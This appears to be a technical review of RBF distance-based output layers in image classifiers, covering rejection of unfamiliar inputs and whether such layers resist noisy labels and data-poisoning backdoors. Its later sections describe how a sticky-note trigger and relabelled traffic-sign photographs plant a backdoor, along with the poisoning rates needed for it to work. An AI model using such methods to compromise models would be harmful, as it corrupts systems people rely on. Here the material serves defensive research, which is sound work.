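The RBF networks of the 1990s compared the input itself with a set of stored centres. Researchers usually found the centres by clustering the training data, then trained a linear classifier on the input's similarity to each centre (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*).

LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998 that read handwritten characters, measured distances between learned features instead. Its last hidden layer had 84 units. For each character, its designers drew a stylised picture of 7 by 12 pixels, gave each pixel the value +1 or −1, and used the resulting 84 numbers as the prototype W_k. The output for class k was the squared distance

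d_k = |h(x) − W_k|²,

and the class with the smallest distance won. Characters that look alike, such as a capital O and a zero, had similar prototypes.

At first the designers kept the prototypes fixed and minimised the average distance between feature vectors and their correct prototypes. If the prototypes can move, this loss has a useless solution in which every prototype and feature vector sits at the same point. They therefore used a second loss for movable prototypes, with a term that keeps the prototypes apart.

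*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) describes how this design fell out of use. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) replaced the RBF layer with a linear layer and softmax, trained with cross-entropy. They reported slightly better accuracy and faster training. The new layer also needed fewer special settings. LeNet-5 passed its features through an S-shaped function whose gradient almost vanishes for large inputs, so its designers had to stretch the function to keep +1 and −1 out of the flat regions. Such settings suited MNIST digits but were hard to transfer to other data.

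### Distances, loss and rejection

Habib Zadeh and colleagues revived the RBF layer with a more general distance,

d_k = |A_kᵀh(x) + b_k|_p^p,

which is the sum of the absolute coordinates of A_kᵀh(x) + b_k, each raised to the power p. If p is 2 and b_k = −A_kᵀW_k, this is a squared distance to the prototype W_k in which the matrix A_k determines how much each direction counts. If A_k is also the identity matrix, it is the distance in LeNet-5.

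Their soft metric learning (SoftML) loss for an example with label y is

d_y + Σ_{j≠y} ln(1 + exp(λ − d_j)).

The first term pulls the example towards the prototype for its label, even when the network already classifies it correctly by a wide margin. The other terms push it away from the remaining prototypes, and each push fades once the squared distance to that prototype is well above λ. The ML loss is a harder version that replaces each logarithm with max(0, λ − d_j), so the push stops once the squared distance reaches λ.

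The same expression gives an output for each class and one for rejection:

p(class k) = exp(−d_k)(1 + exp(λ − d_k)) / Π_j (1 + exp(λ − d_j)),

p(reject) = 1 / Π_j (1 + exp(λ − d_j)).

The SoftML loss is −ln p(class y). Habib Zadeh and colleagues call these outputs probabilities, although they don't sum to one.

Suppose two classes have prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and λ is 2. The last column shows the probability of class 1 under a linear softmax head with weights (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

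| Feature vector | Squared distances | Class 1 | Class 2 | Reject | Linear softmax, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 and 4 | 0.881 | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.982 |
| (2, 0) | 1 and 9 | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.9997 |
| (3, 0) | 4 and 16 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.99999 |
| (10, 0) | 81 and 121 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

As the feature vector moves to the right, the linear head's confidence in class 1 keeps rising, whereas the RBF layer soon rejects the input. The rejection output is the largest exactly when the squared distance to the nearest prototype exceeds a threshold that depends only on λ. Here the threshold is 1.18, so the layer accepts points within about 1.09 units of a prototype. The accepted region is two overlapping discs, with a straight line down the middle separating the classes. A user can also choose the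 threshold separately after training.

### When a distance head is a linear head

Writing z for the feature vector h(x), the negative squared distance is

−d_k = −|z|² + 2W_k · z − |W_k|².

The term |z|² is the same for every class, so it can't affect which prototype is nearest. Class 1 beats class 2 exactly when

2(W_1 − W_2) · z > |W_1|² − |W_2|²,

which describes one side of a straight boundary. A softmax over the negative squared distances cancels the same term. It gives the same probabilities as a linear head with weights 2W_k and offsets −|W_k|², so at (10, 0) in the example it would be almost certain of class 1. Distance by itself therefore doesn't make a classifier cautious.

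Conversely, a linear softmax head can usually be rewritten as a softmax over distances, provided that feature space has at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. The linear head in the original sketch of cats, dogs and trucks gives the same probabilities as a softmax over distances to prototypes at (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The cats cluster around (4, 1), about four units from their prototype at (0, 0.5). A softmax over distances can therefore fit the data well even when its prototypes are far from the examples they represent.

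LeNet-5's second loss differs from this by a single constant. For each example it is

d_y + ln(exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j)).

Without the constant exp(−λ), this is the cross-entropy loss of a linear head. The constant acts as an extra class, "none of these", whose distance is always λ. For an example of class 1 at (10, 0), the loss is 79 with the constant and practically zero without it. The constant makes the loss depend on absolute distance rather than only on which prototype is nearer.

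A classifier's confidence far from the centres also depends on whether the softmax is applied to the Gaussian outputs or to their exponents. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Hein and colleagues that networks with RBF units approach equal class probabilities far from every centre. Those networks apply the softmax to Gaussian outputs such as exp(−81) and exp(−121), which are both practically zero, so each of two classes gets a probability of about 0.5. Applying the softmax to the exponents −81 and −121 would instead give the first class a probability close to 1.

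With a different matrix A_k for each class, the squared terms no longer cancel, so the boundaries can curve. An RBF layer can then enclose one class inside another, which a linear head can't do. This added flexibility could also make some wrong labels easier to fit.

### How the loss treats a mislabelled example

Suppose the prototypes lie at the centres of the three clusters, and a photograph with the features of a typical cat, (4, 1), is labelled "truck". Its squared distance to the truck prototype at (−4, 0) is 65. Training can reduce this loss by moving the prototype or the photograph's features.

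If the prototype is the average of 5,000 feature vectors, moving it by one unit adds 5,000 to the sum of their squared distances, far more than the 65 that the mislabelled photograph contributes. The best compromise moves the prototype by only about 0.002 units. The absolute-distance penalty alone therefore does little to push the RBF layer towards fitting an isolated wrong label. A linear head can fit one more freely, because cross-entropy lets correctly classified examples lie anywhere on their side of the boundary.

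An RBF layer can put more pressure on the feature extractor to fit a wrong label than a linear head does. The pull of the first SoftML term on a feature vector is twice its distance from the prototype, which here is about 16. The pull of the cross-entropy loss in the sketch's linear head is only about 1.25. The ratio depends on the units of feature space, but for fixed prototypes and weights, the pull of a squared distance grows without limit as the feature vector moves away from the prototype, while that of cross-entropy can't exceed the largest distance between two weight vectors.

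If the extractor is flexible enough to move this photograph to the truck prototype, the distance between them becomes zero and the layer scores the photograph as a perfect match for a truck. An extractor that can place every training example freely can also bring the ML loss to exactly zero for random labels, or any other labelling of distinct images, as long as the prototypes are at least √λ apart. The RBF layer does not remove this capacity, so it can help only if the required movement is difficult for the particular extractor and training procedure.

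Unlike cross-entropy with a linear head, the ML loss has a finite optimum. At that optimum, each training example lies at its prototype, so minimising the loss directly pulls examples into the tight clusters that networks with linear heads approach under neural collapse. But a larger λ doesn't make the constraint stricter. Habib Zadeh and colleagues show that multiplying λ by a constant only rescales the optimal distances, because A_k and b_k can grow to match. The scale matters only relative to something fixed, such as the rejection threshold or a penalty on large weights. In their experiments, accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of λ.

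### Why Gaussian units are hard to train

Many RBF networks turn the distance r from a centre into a similarity exp(−r²). The magnitude of its slope is 2r exp(−r²), which is 0.74 at a distance of 1, 0.0007 at 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at 5. Gradient descent therefore hardly moves a centre that starts far from the examples it should represent.

de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, built MNIST classifiers entirely from Gaussian-like units, which measured distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. With true gradients, they reached an accuracy of at most about 85%. de Alfaro then trained them with an artificial slope that falls off more slowly, and accuracy rose to 96.96%. This matched a network of S-shaped units (96.88%) but was below one with ReLU units (98.62%).

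In the last layer, a logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing at large distances, because −ln exp(−r²) is r², whose slope grows with distance. The SoftML loss benefits from this because its first term is the distance itself. Gaussian units in hidden layers have no logarithm directly after them, so their gradients can still vanish.

### Accuracy and rejection on handwritten digits

Habib Zadeh and colleagues compared heads on MNIST using the same small convolutional extractor with ten features. These are test accuracies without rejection, in per cent:

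| Head | ML loss | SoftML loss | LeNet-5 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared distance | 98.46 | 98.35 | 97.18 |
| Absolute differences, two directions per class | 99.22 | 99.23 | 98.93 |

A linear softmax head reached 99.06% accuracy. Plain squared distance with SoftML made about 75% more errors than the linear head. The best RBF layer made 17 fewer errors than the linear head on 10,000 digits, a difference that could easily come from the random starting weights.

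The most accurate form of the layer also constrains the classifier less. For each class, it measures distance in only two directions of a ten-dimensional feature space. A feature vector can move any distance in the other eight without moving away from that class, so the region that the layer accepts for each class is unbounded.

To test rejection, they used adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes designed to cause a wrong prediction. They chose thresholds at which the RBF network still classified 98% or 95% of unaltered test digits correctly. For each of 100 digits, they tried to cause a misclassification into each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the average number of classes for which an attack succeeded. The RBF rows are for the ML loss.

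| Network | One-step attack | Repeated-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Linear softmax, trained with noisy images | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| RBF, 98% threshold | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| RBF, 95% threshold | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| RBF, 95% threshold, trained with noisy images | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that RBF networks are much more resistant to attack than linear ones, and the difference is large when the training images are noisy and the threshold is strict. Without that noise, the repeated-step attack succeeded nearly four times as often against the RBF network at the 98% threshold as against the linear network, although it had to alter the images more. Only the RBF network could reject images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the RBF layer from that of rejection.

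### Detecting unfamiliar images

Two years later, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, trained RBF layers on larger networks. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class the output

K_k = exp(−|M_k h(x) − e_k|² / (2mσ²)),

where M_k is a learned matrix, e_k is a prototype with m coordinates, and σ sets the width. The loss is

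−ln K_y − Σ_{j≠y} ln(1 − K_j),

so its first term is again a squared distance. They blame the earlier difficulties partly on unstable prototypes. DUQ therefore doesn't train the prototypes by gradient descent but sets each one to a running average of its class's transformed features. It also needs a penalty on large weights, because otherwise the prototypes keep moving apart.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this head was 94.2% accurate, compared with 94.1% for a softmax head. An RBF layer therefore does not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

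The researchers then tested whether distance from the nearest prototype could be used to identify images from a different dataset. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image receives a higher certainty than a random unfamiliar one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Softmax head | RBF layer | RBF layer with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
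| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.843 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.927 |

On CIFAR-10, the RBF layer alone was worse than an ordinary softmax head. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse, in which the extractor gives very different images nearly the same features. For example, if an input has two coordinates, both usually between −3 and 3, and only the first affects the label, the extractor can discard the second. The input (1, 1000) then gets the same features as a typical input such as (1, 0), so no distance in feature space can show that (1, 1000) is unusual.

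The gradient penalty discourages collapse by keeping the summed outputs' sensitivity to small changes in the image close to a target value. In a two-dimensional test, the penalty had to prevent too little sensitivity as well as too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain why it works, since a network could still ignore many directions. With the penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.2%, and training took about five times as long as for a softmax network.

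DUQ has been difficult to scale up. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), ResNet-50 networks with DUQ reached reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only after the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Even then, training required carefully chosen settings. Training was more stable and the final results were better with methods that estimate the density of training examples in feature space. One of these methods, deep deterministic uncertainty, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features after training, so distance-based rejection doesn't require an RBF layer during training.

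DUQ nevertheless remains a standard method. The software library *probly* (2026) includes it, with the original width of 0.1 and penalty strength of 0.5, and the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) covers it. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and training.

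### How networks evade the distance constraint

Khanna and colleagues found another way in which training can defeat the purpose of RBF units. They stacked several RBF layers, hoping that an input far from every centre would produce only zeros and so belong to no class. Instead, the network placed centres near every class except one, represented the remaining class by zeros, and put a centre at zero in the last layer. It classified the training examples correctly, but inputs far from all the data also produced zeros, so it confidently assigned them to the remaining class.

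To prevent this, they added a factor that carries a low similarity in one layer forward to all later layers. The network then learned at least one extremely wide unit in each layer. Such a unit outputs nearly 1 even for distant inputs, so the factor had no effect. Their final version reduces a unit's output as it becomes wider. If β is the inverse width and β₀ its value at the start of training, the similarity is

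(β/β₀) exp(−β × distance),

where "distance" may include a power. A unit with one tenth of its initial inverse width can then output at most 0.1. These failures concern unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong labels, but they show that a distance formula constrains a network only if training can't adjust the widths, centres or features to avoid it.

### Prototype networks and harmonic loss

Saralajew and colleagues show that many recent prototype-based image classifiers are RBF networks with a linear layer on top. If the weights of that layer are unrestricted, a distant prototype with a large weight can contribute more to a class score than a near one. Their own classification head restricts the weights so that they act as probabilities, and counts both the presence and the absence of a feature as evidence for a class.

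They also prove a lower bound on how far an input must move before the prediction changes. When a shallow network was trained on MNIST to increase this bound, 15.2% of test digits had predictions guaranteed not to change if the input moved by a distance of 1 or less, compared with 0.2% after ordinary training. Test accuracy was about 87% to 88% in both cases. With a feature extractor, the guarantee applies only to movements in feature space, and a small change to the image may cause a large movement there. The bound also does not cover changes to the training data.

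Their deep network identified bird species with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for an earlier prototype network with the same type of extractor. This gain is not evidence for RBF layers, because the network measured similarity with dot products instead of distances. They used dot products because exponential similarities did not train reliably on a deep extractor.

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, avoid the exponential altogether. Using the ordinary distance r_k to each prototype, they define

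p_k = r_k^(−n) / Σ_j r_j^(−n),

and take −ln p_y as the loss. The exponent n controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. With n = 2 and the two prototypes from the earlier example, the probability of class 1 is 1 at (1, 0), 0.60 at (10, 0) and 0.51 at (100, 0). This head does become less certain far away. With n = 28, which they used for a language model, the probability at (10, 0) is still 0.996.

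The classifier still chooses the class with the nearest prototype, so the boundaries are as straight as before. Baek and colleagues report that the harmonic head could classify a point surrounded by four points of other classes, while a linear head could not. But their linear head had no offsets. A linear head with offsets can reproduce any nearest-prototype rule, including the one that solves this problem. The harmonic loss also strongly pushes the extractor to move a mislabelled example, because the loss goes to infinity as the example approaches the prototype of a class other than its label.

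On MNIST, single-layer networks had almost the same accuracy with harmonic loss (92.49%) and cross-entropy (92.50%). Harmonic loss reduced the delay before generalisation on several small artificial tasks. A version of the language model GPT-2 reached a slightly lower validation loss with harmonic loss (3.146) than with cross-entropy (3.159), but the harmonic loss run used a maximum learning rate ten times higher, so harmonic loss may not be responsible for the improvement.

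*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) tested other distances in the same formula. Cosine distance gave the most consistent accuracy across image datasets, although cross-entropy remained strong on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of them. But cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the points (1, 0) and (10, 0) are equally close to the prototype at (1, 0). A head that uses it can't reject a feature vector for being too long, and the ability to do so was the main difference between the RBF layer and the linear head in the earlier example.

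## Does a radial basis function layer reduce overfitting to poisoned data?

In what seems to be the only direct test on a deep network, an RBF layer increased the amount of poisoned data needed for a backdoor to work but did not prevent the backdoor. *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey, 2021) compared two traffic-sign classifiers, one with an RBF layer and one without. The RBF classifier resisted an amount of poisoned data that made the ordinary one give the attacker's label to 90% of images containing the trigger, but both failed when more was added. The two networks also differed in their loss function and the range of their features, so classifying by distance may not explain the RBF network's greater resistance.

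### The argument for a distance head

To work, a backdoor trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) describes this with an inequality. Let f(x) be the score of the attacker's target class minus the score of the true class. Suppose training fits every label, including the false ones, by a margin of at least τ. Then f is below −τ for a clean image x and above τ for the same image with the trigger δ added. For a small trigger, a linear approximation gives

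δ · ∇f(x) > 2τ.

A linear head can produce this change with a single feature. In the three-dimensional sketch of cats, dogs and trucks, one large weight on the trigger's feature turned "cat" into "truck".

With a distance head, a single feature has much less effect. Suppose the cat and truck prototypes are at the cluster centres, (4, 1, 0) and (−4, 0, 0). A triggered cat at (4, 1, t) is at squared distance t² from the cat prototype and 65 + t² from the truck prototype. The trigger adds the same amount to both, so no value of t changes the prediction.

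Poisoned images can shift the truck prototype, but a few of them shift it only slightly. Suppose the prototype is the average of all images labelled "truck", and a fraction p of these are triggered cats. The triggered cats are then closer to the truck prototype than to the cat prototype only if

t² > 65(1 − p)² / (1 − (1 − p)²).

If p is 5%, t must be above 24.5, about three times the distance between the two cluster centres. If p is 35%, t must be above 6.9. If t is smaller, the extractor also has to change the ordinary features and move the triggered cats most of the way to the trucks.

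If training achieves neither, the poisoned images stay far from the prototype for their label. A defender could then find them by sorting each class's training images by distance.

Burruss and colleagues state only parts of this argument. They hypothesise that the non-linearity of the RBF layer makes a network less susceptible to anomalies, and they expect poisoned training images to lie further from the prototype for their label than clean ones. They do not discuss large weights on trigger features. Habib Zadeh and colleagues, who designed the loss that Burruss and colleagues used, mention that the extractor may map inputs that the network should reject into the accepted part of feature space. They consider this uncommon, but an attacker who plants a backdoor is trying to cause it.

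### The traffic-sign experiment

The German Traffic Sign Benchmark has 39,209 training photographs of 43 kinds of sign. To poison it, Burruss and colleagues took random photographs of signs other than "80 km/h", added a yellow sticky note at a random position and changed the label to that sign. They then trained two versions of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, for 150 epochs. One had the usual linear head and cross-entropy loss. The other had an RBF layer and the SoftML loss, and passed its features through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which limits each one to between −1 and 1. They tested both on 11,430 clean photographs and 1,200 with the sticky note.

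The table gives the attack success rates that they report in their text. The numbers of images are estimates.

| Reported share poisoned | Approximate number of images | Share of all training images | Ordinary ResNet20 | ResNet20 with RBF layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0.3% | above 30% | – |
| 35% | 720 | 1.8% | 90% | negligible |
| 53% | 1,090 | 2.8% | – | 30% |
| 70% | 1,430 | 3.7% | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |

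The estimates are necessary because the paper describes the amount of poison inconsistently. Its introduction gives 35% of the dataset, but its results section gives 35% of the "class data". In a related experiment, Burruss and colleagues used 179, 358, 717, 1,075 and 1,434 poisoned images. These numbers match the 9%, 17%, 35%, 52% and 70% marked on their graph if the total is about 2,050 images, a plausible size for one class. Elsewhere they equate 1,075 images with 43% and 1,434 with 58%, which implies a total of about 2,500. A caption gives the number of poisoned training images as 1,200, which is the number of triggered test images.

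This doesn't change which network did better, but anyone who reads 35% as a share of the full training set will overestimate by a factor of about 19 how much poisoned data the RBF network tolerated.

Burruss and colleagues also report that the two networks had similar accuracy on the test data. This matters because a network that learns less overall will also learn less of a backdoor. But they give no accuracy figures, and the graph they cite for the claim shows attack success rate on its vertical axis rather than accuracy.

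Their formula for the SoftML loss contains an apparent misprint. The terms that should push an example away from the other prototypes use the distance to its own prototype instead. With 43 classes, the misprinted loss would be lowest when every example had a squared distance of λ + 3.7 from its own prototype, regardless of where the other prototypes were. A network trained with this loss would hardly learn to classify, so they presumably used the correct formula.

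Burruss's master's thesis, *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Security Threats*, also concludes that deep RBF networks are less susceptible to poisoning, and recommends them as replacements for ordinary classifiers in cyber-physical systems such as self-driving cars. The paper grew out of the thesis, so the two are not independent evidence. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment.

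### Finding the poisoned images by distance

Burruss and colleagues then tested whether distance could identify the poisoned training images. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a random poisoned image lies further from its label's prototype than a random clean image does from its own. The AUROC was 1.0 with up to 1,075 poisoned images and 0.89 with 1,434.

With about 1,075 poisoned images, distance still separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, although the backdoor already worked on about 30% of triggered test images. This is possible because a triggered image can be closer to the "80 km/h" prototype than to any other prototype and still be further from it than genuine 80 km/h signs are. Distance may therefore be more useful for cleaning a training set than for making the trained network resistant to the backdoor.

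When poisoned images were sparse, the RBF network found more of them on average than activation clustering, an existing defence that looks for separate groups among the features of each class. The RBF network wrongly flagged up to 5,000 clean images, whereas activation clustering sometimes flagged more than 15,000.

Even 5,000 is about 13% of the clean images. If 717 images were poisoned and the method flagged them all, about seven in eight flagged images would still be clean. Clean images that lie far from their prototype are probably unusual, such as signs photographed in poor light, so deleting them could reduce accuracy on rare cases.

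The choice of threshold also favoured the RBF network. Burruss and colleagues flagged every image with a squared distance above 1.72, a value they chose to cover the tail of the poisoned images' distances. Choosing it this way apparently required knowing which images were poisoned, which a defender would not know. Where the AUROC was close to 1, a better threshold would have avoided most of the false positives, but a defender would need some way to find it.

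Rejection could also have lowered the RBF network's attack success rate, because Burruss and colleagues do not state whether a rejected triggered image counted as a failed attack. The ordinary network could not reject images. RBF networks can also reject clean images. In another experiment in the same paper, an RBF network that steered a model car rejected about a quarter of 908 clean images before the researchers introduced a stricter threshold.

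### Does the loss resist wrong labels?

For plain squared distances d_k = |z − W_k|², the gradient of the SoftML loss with respect to a feature vector z with label y is

2(z − W_y) − 2 Σ_{j≠y} q_j(z − W_j), where q_j = 1/(1 + exp(d_j − λ)).

The first term is the attraction to the labelled prototype, and it grows with distance. For a linear head with cross-entropy, the gradient is p_y − 1 with respect to the label's score and p_k with respect to any other class's score, so neither can exceed 1 in size.

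For the cat at (4, 1) with the label "truck", the attraction was about 16 under the SoftML loss and 1.25 under the linear head. If the feature vector could move freely at a speed equal to this force, the attraction alone under SoftML would carry it halfway to the truck prototype, where the prediction changes, in 0.35 units of time. With the linear head, it would need about 4.5 units to reach the truck region. By this calculation, the RBF layer should fit the wrong label sooner.

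Burruss and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's steps by the recent size of that weight's gradients. The overall size of the gradients therefore matters less than how strongly a mislabelled example pulls compared with the correct ones. Under SoftML, a correctly labelled cat one unit from its prototype has an attraction of 2, and the mislabelled cat pulls eight times as hard. Under the linear head, a correct label at (4, 1) gives a pull of 0.24, and the wrong label pulls about five times as hard.

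This comparison changes during training. With a linear head, the influence of a correct example fades as its probability approaches one, so labels the network has not yet fitted come to cause most of the changes. Under SoftML, a correct example that moves away from its prototype is always pulled back towards it.

The restoring pull is a better reason than distance itself to expect resistance to poisoned data. To fit one cat image labelled "truck", the extractor has to move that image in feature space without moving the cat images that resemble it. Under SoftML, the loss rises for every correctly labelled cat image that moves too, whereas with a linear head those images can move almost freely on their side of the boundary.

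A sticky note, however, lets the extractor easily move the poisoned images in feature space without moving the clean ones. On this reasoning, an RBF layer should help more against isolated wrong labels than against a backdoor, but Burruss and colleagues tested only a backdoor.

The slope of a Gaussian unit almost vanishes far from its centre. With a loss of 1 − exp(−r²), where r is the distance to the labelled prototype, a cat labelled "truck" would lie far from the "truck" prototype and hardly affect training. Taghanaki (2019) similarly argues in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* that small changes to an input affect a Gaussian unit less the further the input lies from the unit's centre.

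But such a loss also ignores correct examples that start far from their prototype. The SoftML loss does not ignore them, which also makes it sensitive to outliers. One possible compromise is to train with squared distances until clusters form, then cap the loss so that distant examples no longer influence training. This would work only if the network had not already fitted the wrong labels by then.

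### Could the bounded features be responsible?

The tanh before the RBF layer could account for much of the resistance. Habib Zadeh and colleagues had removed such functions because their gradients vanish for large inputs. Burruss and colleagues put one back because they found it performed sufficiently well.

If a feature is 0.99 for a poisoned image and −0.99 in the prototype for its false label, the gradient of the squared distance with respect to that feature has a magnitude of 3.96. The tanh multiplies this by its slope, 1 − 0.99² = 0.02, so only 0.08 reaches the extractor. If the feature were zero, the extractor would receive 1.98, about 25 times as much. A poisoned image that starts close to the prototype of its true class may therefore stay there because the tanh makes its gradient so small. A tanh before a linear head would weaken the gradient in the same way.

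Bounded features also limit the trigger's effect. In the sketch, a triggered cat could cross the boundary if the extractor made t large enough, which tanh prevents. Suppose the prototypes for two classes have opposite values, +1 and −1, in 20 features and agree in the rest. An image at one prototype has a squared distance of 80 to the other. Switching one of the 20 features reduces the difference between its two squared distances by 8, so more than ten must switch to change the prediction. A linear head could still give a single feature a large weight, so combining bounded features with a distance head may give the strongest protection.

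There is evidence that bounding activations can weaken a backdoor without a distance head. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) capped the outputs of hidden units in CIFAR-10 networks that already contained backdoors. They chose the caps with 50 clean images and left all the weights unchanged, including those of the linear head. With a small patch as the trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 2.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.4%. With a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time on average, and the results varied widely between runs.

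Wang and colleagues added the caps after training, when the network could no longer adapt to them. In the traffic-sign experiment, the tanh was present during training, so the extractor could have learned to represent the trigger within the bounds.

The tanh also undermines the claim by Burruss and colleagues, citing Habib Zadeh and colleagues, that the constant λ can be chosen arbitrarily. This constant sets how far apart the loss pushes examples and wrong prototypes. The original argument was that a network can compensate for a larger λ by enlarging its distances. With plain distances and features confined between −1 and 1, the network cannot do this freely, so λ could affect both the clusters and the resistance to poison.

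### Distance heads and noisy labels

The closest test with accidental label errors replaced only the classification head. In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary softmax networks on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, then froze the feature extractors. They calculated the average feature vector for each label and assigned each new image to the label with the closest average. Their distance measure gives less weight to directions in which features vary widely within classes, but the weighting is the same for every class, so the boundaries are still straight.

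They also tried a more robust average. For each label, they started with a random half of the examples, calculated its mean and spread, and replaced that half with the half of all the label's examples closest to the mean. After two rounds, they used only the examples in the final half. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, by the share of training labels that were wrong.

| Network and head | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
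|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, softmax | 94.11 | 81.01 | 72.34 | 55.42 |
| DenseNet, plain class means | 94.18 | 85.12 | 76.75 | 60.14 |
| DenseNet, robust class means | 94.22 | 86.54 | 80.27 | 67.67 |
| ResNet-34, softmax | 94.76 | 80.88 | 61.98 | 39.96 |
| ResNet-34, plain class means | 94.80 | 82.97 | 65.92 | 42.76 |
| ResNet-34, robust class means | 94.76 | 83.86 | 68.03 | 44.87 |

Plain class means scored 2 to 5 points higher at every noise level and no lower on clean labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy found no such gain when they replaced the head of ResNet-18, possibly because their replacement head did not weight directions.

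When features are unbounded, an adversary can move a plain average arbitrarily far by replacing a single example. Among 5,000 feature vectors, one that lies a million units away shifts the average by 200 units. The robust average has a breakdown point near 50%, meaning that an adversary must replace about half the examples to move it arbitrarily far. The tanh may also have helped Burruss and colleagues by keeping features between −1 and 1, because replacing one of 5,000 examples can then move each coordinate of the plain average by at most 0.0004.

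These results support using distances to class averages, but not the whole case for an RBF layer. The extractors were trained with softmax, so no distance loss had shaped their features. Lee and colleagues also prove the advantage of the robust average only for mislabelled examples that scatter more widely than correct ones, but images with the same trigger may form a tight cluster.

Other studies of noisy labels used prototypes alongside additional defences. *Prototypical Classifier for Robust Class-Imbalanced Learning* (2021) combined prototypes with a method for detecting wrong labels. On datasets with both wrong labels and unequal class sizes, the combination was about 9% more accurate on average than cross-entropy training. The paper attributes its larger gains at high noise levels to the detection method.

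Shallow RBF networks also benefited from extra protection. In *L-GEM based robust learning against poisoning attack*, Zhang, Chan and Tang (2015) scored each training example by a bound on the classifier's error around it, then resampled the training set according to these scores. The bound depends on how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The resulting network outperformed an ordinary RBF network when an attacker had flipped labels, so the RBF units alone had not removed all the harm.

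Systems that use prototypes can also resist backdoor attacks for reasons unrelated to distance. Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPFL* that standard backdoor attacks succeeded about 10–20% of the time when participants in joint training shared only class prototypes, compared with over 80% when they shared whole models. They attribute the lower rate to the attacks leaving decision layers unaffected and to differences between participants' data.

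### Experiments that could separate the causes

Burruss and colleagues compared only the networks in the top and bottom rows of this table. Testing the networks in the rows between them would show which change made the difference.

| Features | Head | Loss | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Linear | Cross-entropy | Ordinary network, for comparison |
| Bounded by tanh | Linear | Cross-entropy | Whether bounded features are enough |
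| Unbounded | Linear | Cross-entropy plus a penalty on distance from the class mean | Whether tight clusters are enough |
| Unbounded | Distance | Cross-entropy over distances | Whether the form of the head is enough |
| Unbounded | Distance | SoftML | Whether the distance loss works without tanh |
| Bounded by tanh | Distance | Cross-entropy over distances | Whether bounds and a distance head work without SoftML |
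| Bounded by tanh | Distance | SoftML | The full RBF network |

Tight clusters are a serious alternative explanation for any reduction in overfitting, because SoftML pulls each class together regardless of which head makes the final decision. Truong and colleagues tested regularisers against backdoors, including two losses that encourage clustering. Regularisation usually lowered the attack success rate, but some forms had no effect or raised it slightly.

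A further experiment could swap the heads of trained networks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) freezes a trained extractor and compares a linear softmax head, a maximum-margin linear head and a prototype head on the same features. The paper studies altered test images, but the same design would work with poisoned training data. If a linear head fitted to the RBF network's features also resisted the backdoor, the protection would come from the features rather than from the decision rule.

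Each comparison needs several random starts, equal tuning effort, and more than one trigger and target class. The tests should count rejected images separately from failed attacks. They should also include correctly labelled poisoned images whose features lie close to the target class, because a search for images far from their labelled prototype would miss them.

Researchers should also record the share of poisoned training labels that each network fits after every epoch. Burruss and colleagues stopped training after 150 epochs and noted that RBF units make a network difficult to train. Their RBF network may just have been slower to learn the backdoor. If so, stopping an ordinary network earlier might give the same protection.

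The most direct test of overfitting would be to train the full RBF network and an ordinary ResNet20 on traffic signs with completely random labels. If the RBF network fits these labels as easily as the ResNet20 does, the layer has not reduced the network's capacity to memorise. If it can't fit them even after much longer training, but still matches the ResNet20 on clean signs, including the rare ones, that would be strong evidence for the proposal.

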